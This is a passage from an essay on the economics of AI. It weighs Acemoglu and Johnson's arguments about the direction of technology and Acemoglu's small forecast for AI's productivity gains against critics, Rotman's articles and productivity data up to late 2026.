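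Governments have steered innovation for other purposes. Subsidies helped to make solar panels cheap, and Acemoglu and Johnson find the example of clean energy encouraging. But they concede that it is "much harder" to determine how a digital technology will affect wages than how an energy source will affect the climate, and that a tax on automation is not currently practical. They propose instead to subsidise technologies that raise labour's share of income. Smith asks how an official could know which technologies will do that before they exist, and I know of no good answer in the book. AI experts, for example, expected software to replace radiologists, but demand for radiologists went up.

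Smith would rather raise workers' share afterwards, through wage subsidies, seats on company boards and sectoral bargaining. Sectoral bargaining is Acemoglu's own favourite, so the two are closer than the tone of the review suggests. Acemoglu wants more because a union that asks only for higher wages gives the firm a reason to automate, so he thinks unions must bargain over technology too. A wage subsidy avoids this problem because it makes workers cheaper to employ. Acemoglu also opposes a universal basic income, partly because he doubts politicians would deliver it and partly because he thinks people need to contribute through work.

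Gans accepts more of the history. He finds it compelling that countries with stronger labour institutions made different choices about technology and still have globally competitive firms. Comparing countries in this way probably gives better evidence than comparing one century with another. But he rejects the book's view of AI, which he thinks assumes that the productivity gains are small and that the firms adopting it are short-sighted. He cites programmers whose productivity rose by as much as 50 per cent with an AI assistant, and argues that adopting AI is so disruptive that firms do so only when the gain is large.

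In the book, Acemoglu and Johnson answer that people are already good at most of what they do, and that much of their skill is tacit and depends on context, so replacing them tends to disappoint. They also wrote that AI could not perform essential tasks involving "social interaction, adaptation, flexibility, and communication". Language models now do a good deal of this work, so Gans's first point is much stronger than it was in 2023. His second point is weaker, because a tax system that favours machines can make a poor machine profitable even for a firm that plans carefully. Large productivity gains also don't guarantee that workers receive any of them, and Gans says he is still worried about the uneven distribution of power.

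Acemoglu and Gans resumed the argument in October 2026, in posts collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). Acemoglu writes that if AI will shape the future of a democratic society, "its direction is for democratic institutions to decide". Gans objects to Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI to safe domains, arguing that it would slow discovery and leave experiments to a few. He would rather let people try things and deal with harms as they appear. That approach works best for harms that people can notice and reverse, but a trade that has disappeared is hard to bring back.

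Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, criticizes Acemoglu and Johnson from the other side. In *Economists Being Economists*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he complains that they call choice the most important thing about technology without explaining what it is. He argues that saying an outcome was not inevitable is a truism and does not show that any particular alternative was available. By Acemoglu and Johnson's own account, firms adopt worker-friendly technology when labour is scarce and workers are strong, which Sarewitz takes to mean that firms do so when they have no choice. He would rather drop the talk of choice and say plainly that wages will stay unequal as long as corporations have so much more power than workers.

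He's right about the word. Acemoglu's remarks to Zickuhr suggest a more careful version of the claim, in which political struggles change who controls a technology and what they find profitable, without anyone selecting the technology from a set of options. This version fits the history better, but it also makes redirecting technology much harder, since persuading engineers to care about machine usefulness would achieve little unless institutions changed too. Acemoglu conceded in the 2023 lecture that there is "some degree of optimism" in saying that society can redirect technology.

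### Rotman on direction and power

Rotman criticised the direction of technology seven years before the book appeared. For MIT Technology Review's *Dear Silicon Valley* (2016), he visited X, the Alphabet laboratory working on driverless cars and internet balloons, and asked why such inventions were doing so little for the economy. US productivity had grown by 1.3 per cent a year since 2005, compared with 2.8 per cent in the decade before. Chad Syverson, a Chicago economist, calculated that the slowdown had cost about $8,400 per American by 2015.

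Rotman's complaint then was about neglected industries. He cited an estimate that manufacturing, health care and other physical industries made up 80 per cent of the economy but only 35 per cent of investment in information technology. Start-ups in energy and materials were failing or scaling back, and Autor told him that cheap computing does not make a battery store more energy. Rotman also repeated a 2010 warning from Andy Grove, the former head of Intel, that a country that stops manufacturing loses both jobs and the ability to invent. He does not mention Acemoglu or unions in the essay, and better batteries would have met most of his demands even if their production had been automated.

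By March 2023, Rotman's question was much closer to the book's. In his account of generative AI, the pursuit of human-like machines risked replacing people and pushing down wages, but the same models might help less skilled workers do better work. He wrote in the article's title that "we need to decide" how ChatGPT changes the economy. Sarewitz's question about *Power and Progress* applies here too, because it isn't obvious who "we" are, or how a call centre worker would take part in the decision.

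The January 2024 article is further from Acemoglu and Johnson's view. Rotman agrees with Compton's 1938 essay, which comes close to the productivity bandwagon for industry as a whole and which Best of AI describes as still relevant to today's fears. Acemoglu and Johnson would say that Compton was lucky in his timing. Congress had given American unions strong legal protection in 1935, and the decades after World War II met both of Acemoglu and Johnson's conditions. The same prediction made in Manchester in 1790 would have taken most of a century to come true for most workers.

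Rotman ends his August 2024 article, "How to fine-tune AI for prosperity", by holding the large AI companies responsible for making the technology useful across the economy, though he doubts that they will accept that responsibility. Acemoglu and Johnson would share his doubt and see it as the reason to look to unions, tax law and competition policy for what they call countervailing power. They also appeal to engineers' consciences, but don't expect that to be enough.

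Rotman shares their account of technology's direction, some of which he had reached on his own, much more than their account of power. He has worried about who owns the machines since at least 2015, and he recognizes that a few companies control AI. But in these articles he mostly asks those companies to choose better, and says much less about who could force them to. A firm can agree with such an appeal and still buy software that lets it employ fewer people.

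## Acemoglu's forecast of small gains from AI

Software that replaces workers may still make a country richer on average. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) estimates that AI will raise US total factor productivity (TFP) by a total of no more than 0.66 per cent over about ten years. An economy that produced $100 of goods and services would get at most an extra 66 cents from the same labour and capital.

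### The calculation

Acemoglu relies on a version of a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain in TFP is roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving. If a tenth of all spending goes on tasks that become 20 per cent cheaper, the economy gains about 2 per cent. Even a very large improvement in a task that few people do adds very little. The rule covers AI that helps workers as well as AI that replaces them, but it is only an approximation and works best for small changes.

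Acemoglu takes four inputs from other research:

- About 20 per cent of US labour tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could perform them or substantially speed them up.
- Firms could profitably use AI for 23 per cent of those exposed tasks within ten years.
- AI saves 27 per cent of the labour cost of a task, the average from an experiment with ChatGPT for writing and a study of an AI assistant in a call centre.
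- Labour makes up about 53.5 per cent of the cost of the affected work. The rest is mostly equipment and buildings, on which Acemoglu assumes no saving.

Multiplied together, they give the forecast:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent

The first two inputs mean that AI affects 4.6 per cent of the economy in ten years, the "about 5 per cent" Acemoglu often mentions in interviews. The other two mean that AI cuts the cost of this work by 14.4 per cent.

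The 23 per cent is probably the weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a system built for its own task, such as checking the ingredients in a bakery. Firms can rent a language model by the month and use it for many tasks, so a larger share of language tasks may be worth automating. The other inputs are also dated. The exposure figure comes from a 2023 assessment, made with help from GPT-4, of what AI could do or was expected to do soon, and the savings figure is based on tools from about the same time.

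Acemoglu thinks that even 0.66 per cent may be too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. These tasks, such as writing a standard piece of code, have a clear measure of success. In harder tasks, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough, the right answer depends on context, and AI mostly has to learn by copying people who may be wrong. He estimates that at most 73 per cent of exposed tasks are easy and supposes that AI saves a quarter as much on the others, though he calls these assumptions speculative. They leave about 80 per cent of the original gain (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25), or 0.53 per cent.

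Marginal Revolution's April 2024 blog post, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, quotes the first draft's upper limit of 0.71 per cent. The limit is 0.66 per cent in both the later working paper of the same name and the published article used here. Lowering the labour share from 57 to 53.5 per cent would reduce 0.71 to 0.66, which probably explains the change. When Rotman wrote "around 0.6%" in August 2024, he was rounding the same forecast to a figure between the upper limit and the estimate discounted for hard tasks.

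Gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, would grow by more than TFP because firms would also invest in more equipment. Acemoglu puts the GDP gain at 0.93 to 1.16 per cent over the decade, or up to 1.56 per cent if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation. With the discount for hard tasks, the lower estimate is at most 0.90 per cent. The extra investment doesn't by itself make people better off, because it uses money that could have gone to consumption.

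Acemoglu counts deepfakes, manipulative advertising and AI-powered hacking as new tasks that can add to GDP while making people worse off. In one very rough example based on research into social media, GDP appears to rise by 2 per cent while welfare falls by the equivalent of 0.72 per cent of consumption.

### How much the inputs matter

The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got 6.8 per cent, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists both sets of inputs and lets readers try their own. The last column below shows Acemoglu's result when one of his four inputs is replaced with Aghion and Bunel's.

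| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share profitable to hand to AI | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four changed | | | 6.8% |

Changing any one input does not bring Acemoglu's estimate close to 6.8 per cent. Aghion and Bunel are more optimistic about every input, and the formula multiplies the inputs together, so the differences compound. Their cost saving of 40 per cent is plausible for a tool that drafts text or code. The formula is useful mainly because a forecaster who uses it has to say which tasks will change and how much cheaper they will get.

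People can also reject Acemoglu's choice of what to include. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024), he says that critics may think his exclusions are "a big deal" or his numbers too modest, and that either view is "completely fine". He leaves out improvements to tasks that machines already do and doesn't add a gain from useful new tasks. Other economists expect further gains as displaced workers move to more productive jobs, but he thinks these would be small. He also leaves out scientific discovery, the omission that matters most for the comparison with Rotman.

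### Rotman on factories and discovery

Rotman's August 2024 article, "How to fine-tune AI for prosperity", contrasts Acemoglu's forecast with those of Goldman Sachs and Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. In 2023 Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over ten years. That compounds to about 16 per cent, at least ten times Acemoglu's estimate for GDP. Korinek is more optimistic. Acemoglu cites a 2024 paper by Korinek and Suh in which GDP grows by 100 per cent in ten years in the baseline case and by 300 per cent in an aggressive one.

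These forecasters mostly disagree about what AI will be able to do. Korinek considers machines that can perform essentially all human work, in which case Acemoglu's 4.6 per cent of the economy is irrelevant. Korinek has since worked with Charles Jones and others on three scenarios to 2030, in a 2026 paper hosted by the AI company Anthropic. According to the MIT Stone Center, TFP rises over six years by 0.7 per cent in the modest scenario, 3.1 per cent in the substantial one and 13.4 per cent in the extreme one. The gain in the modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's total but comes four years sooner.

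Rotman reports that Acemoglu finds generative AI impressive but thinks its makers concentrate on products that have little to do with the largest industries. Manufacturing is Rotman's main example. A factory worker might like to photograph a faulty machine and ask an AI model for advice, but the model's training data, mostly from the internet, contain little about how that machine behaves. Manufacturers have much of the relevant data in their own systems, often in incompatible formats, and a small firm may have nobody who can turn it into a working tool. In the formula, such obstacles lower the share of exposed tasks that firms can profitably use AI for.

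Rotman thinks AI could matter most by helping scientists discover new materials, drugs and other inventions, though the economic benefits would take decades. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, explain why discovery could be so important. A light bulb adds to productivity growth only while people are installing it, whereas a microscope makes research more efficient and so can keep growth higher for much longer. They find signs that generative AI resembles both the microscope and the electric dynamo, which led to a long series of further inventions. Acemoglu's calculation treats AI more like a light bulb, a single improvement to existing work.

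Acemoglu accepts that AI could have revolutionary effects by changing how science works, and mentions protein folding and new crystal structures. He deliberately leaves these effects out of his forecast because he doesn't expect large advances of this kind within ten years. Rotman is mostly looking at a longer period rather than contradicting the forecast, so both men could be right. Neither treats 0.66 per cent as the total value of AI.

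### Waiting for the J curve

By December 2025, when Rotman discussed AI and the economy with Richard Waters of the *Financial Times*, the usual explanation for weak results was that firms needed more time. Brynjolfsson's version of this argument is called the productivity J curve. A firm that adopts a major technology first spends heavily on reorganising work, training staff and cleaning up data. Official statistics count most of this effort as a cost and leave out the know-how it creates, so measured productivity stagnates or falls. Later the firm produces more without repeating the effort, and measured productivity rises steeply.

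Rotman objects that digital technology has already had a long time to produce gains. The boom of the 1990s fits the J curve, but smartphones, social media and apps such as Uber never brought a second boom. This is a good argument against simply waiting, though it doesn't refute the J curve, because the first boom did follow years of apparently wasted spending on computers. Disappointing figures could mean either that a technology is at the bottom of a J curve or that it will never do much.

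Waters had mentioned an MIT study in which 95 per cent of generative AI projects produced no return, and Rotman called the figure telling. The study is *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. They counted a project as a success only if it got beyond the pilot stage and had a measurable effect when assessed about six months after the pilot.

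The 95 per cent figure is weak evidence. Conference guests are not a random sample, much of the evidence is what people said about their own firms, and six months is a short time for a company to change how it works. The figure also seems to count companies that never tried. Of the organisations in the study, 60 per cent had looked at specialised AI tools, 20 per cent had run a pilot and 5 per cent had put one into use, so about a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. Many more organisations, around 40 per cent, had deployed general chatbots. The researchers also conclude that companies need AI that learns and remembers, which is close to what their own project is trying to make possible.

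A survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which Baily and colleagues cite, had a similar but less dramatic result. In early 2025, 80 per cent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their overall earnings. It is reasonable to conclude that most firms had gained little from AI by then, but the claim that 95 per cent of projects fail is much less reasonable.

Rotman wanted AI companies to adapt their models to the needs of nurses, teachers and factory workers instead of blaming employers for using the technology badly. Some companies had given AI as the reason for large layoffs, and he worried that they were only cutting costs for the short term. Such layoffs may be another case of so-so automation. Rotman thought the big gains would come from new kinds of work and more capable workers, and said Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu agreed.

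Waters replied that some analysts think AI can affect much more of today's work, citing McKinsey's figure of 60 per cent against Acemoglu's 20 per cent. Acemoglu's 20 per cent is the share he considers exposed to AI, before he removes the tasks where AI would cost more than it saves. Removing them leaves only 4.6 per cent of the economy. It is fair to compare 60 with 20 as estimates of what AI might be able to do, but the comparison makes Acemoglu's forecast look more generous than it is.

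The difference in exposure also can't explain most of the gap between the two forecasts. As the table shows, raising exposure to 60 per cent increases Acemoglu's result to only 2 per cent over ten years, or about 0.2 percentage points a year. Waters cited McKinsey's top estimate of 3.4 per cent a year. McKinsey must therefore expect much faster adoption, larger savings or both. Its estimate also includes automation technologies other than generative AI.

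### The forecast in late 2026

Acemoglu has hardly changed his numbers. In June 2026 he still expected AI to raise TFP by about 0.55 per cent over the next decade and thought firms would profitably automate about 5 per cent of tasks in the near term (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He said huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he doubted was near. He thought current models still failed at work that depends on judgement, such as reading the mood of a room or connecting ideas from different fields.

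The forecast is therefore more conditional than its precision to two decimal places implies. If AI becomes reliable at most office work well before 2034, the 20 per cent and the 23 per cent will both be far too low. Acemoglu still expects slow progress, for reasons he gives in his July essay (in the Chinese version at Huxiu). In 1997 the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking already recognised 95 per cent of words correctly, yet consumers gained little from speech recognition for the next two decades, because of corporate takeovers, products aimed at the wrong market and poor compatibility. He thinks AI similarly lacks good applications. He also discussed apps with MIT Technology Review in May 2026, along with AI agents and technology companies' hiring of economists, according to MIT Stone Center's *Three things in AI to watch, according to a Nobel-winning economist* (2026).

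The speech recognition example is less reassuring than it seems, because language models do many jobs and have improved enormously since the studies behind Acemoglu's inputs. Dragon did only one job, and an error rate of one word in twenty is tiresome in a long letter. In October 2026, in his exchange with Gans, Acemoglu wrote that current models undoubtedly have "impressive capabilities" and agreed that AI is potentially transformative. This view is consistent with his forecast only if firms take a long time to use what the models can do.

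US output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is well above the 1.3 per cent that Rotman complained about in 2016 and close to the average since 1947. In the third quarter alone, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, but at only 0.3 per cent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The weak manufacturing figure fits Rotman's worry about factories, but one quarter is too short to show much.

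None of this can confirm or refute Acemoglu's forecast, which covers only the part of TFP growth that AI causes. He estimates that part at less than 0.07 percentage points a year. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised average productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, largely because people had worked fewer hours than it first thought. That revision is about three times the annual effect he expects from AI. Larger forecasts are easier to test. In Korinek's extreme scenario, AI adds an average of 2.1 points a year to TFP, which is as much as all the growth in output per hour over the past year, so the economy isn't on that path yet.

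Productivity also rises when firms run their staff and machines harder. Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes this effect in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). By that measure, productivity grew by only 0.2 per cent in a year, while the headline figure for the last quarter of 2025 was an annual rate of 1.8 per cent. Frey expects AI to do less for growth than computers did around 2000. His figures predate the strong third quarter of 2026, but they are a good reason not to credit AI with every rise in the headline number.

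AI has changed programming more than almost any other work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is one step in making software, and someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find users. The rise in releases is still sizeable. If the same number of people worked the same hours, each release took about 23 per cent less labour, which is close to the 27 per cent that Acemoglu assumes. Using the rise in coding activity in the formula instead would produce far too high a forecast.

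AI has also begun to make important discoveries in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in his post *VP ≠ VNP*, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". A month earlier, OpenAI had released a proof that the quantum theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof in November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). These results seem to weaken Acemoglu's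 reason for leaving discovery out of his forecast, which was that large advances were unlikely within ten years, though a proof adds nothing to GDP by itself.

Mathematics is a special case because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to build anything. Protein design is closer to the new drugs and materials that Rotman hopes for. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins based on designs by its general-purpose models. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. The proteins showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

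Rotman's "decades" include the time it takes to find something new and turn it into a product that people buy. AI has shortened the search for some mathematical proofs and may be doing the same in biology. There is much less evidence that it has shortened the path from discovery to product. A protein that binds to its target in a dish may still be toxic, hard to manufacture or useless against the disease, and companies usually need years of trials to find out. Sales of the resulting drug add to GDP only once hospitals start buying it.
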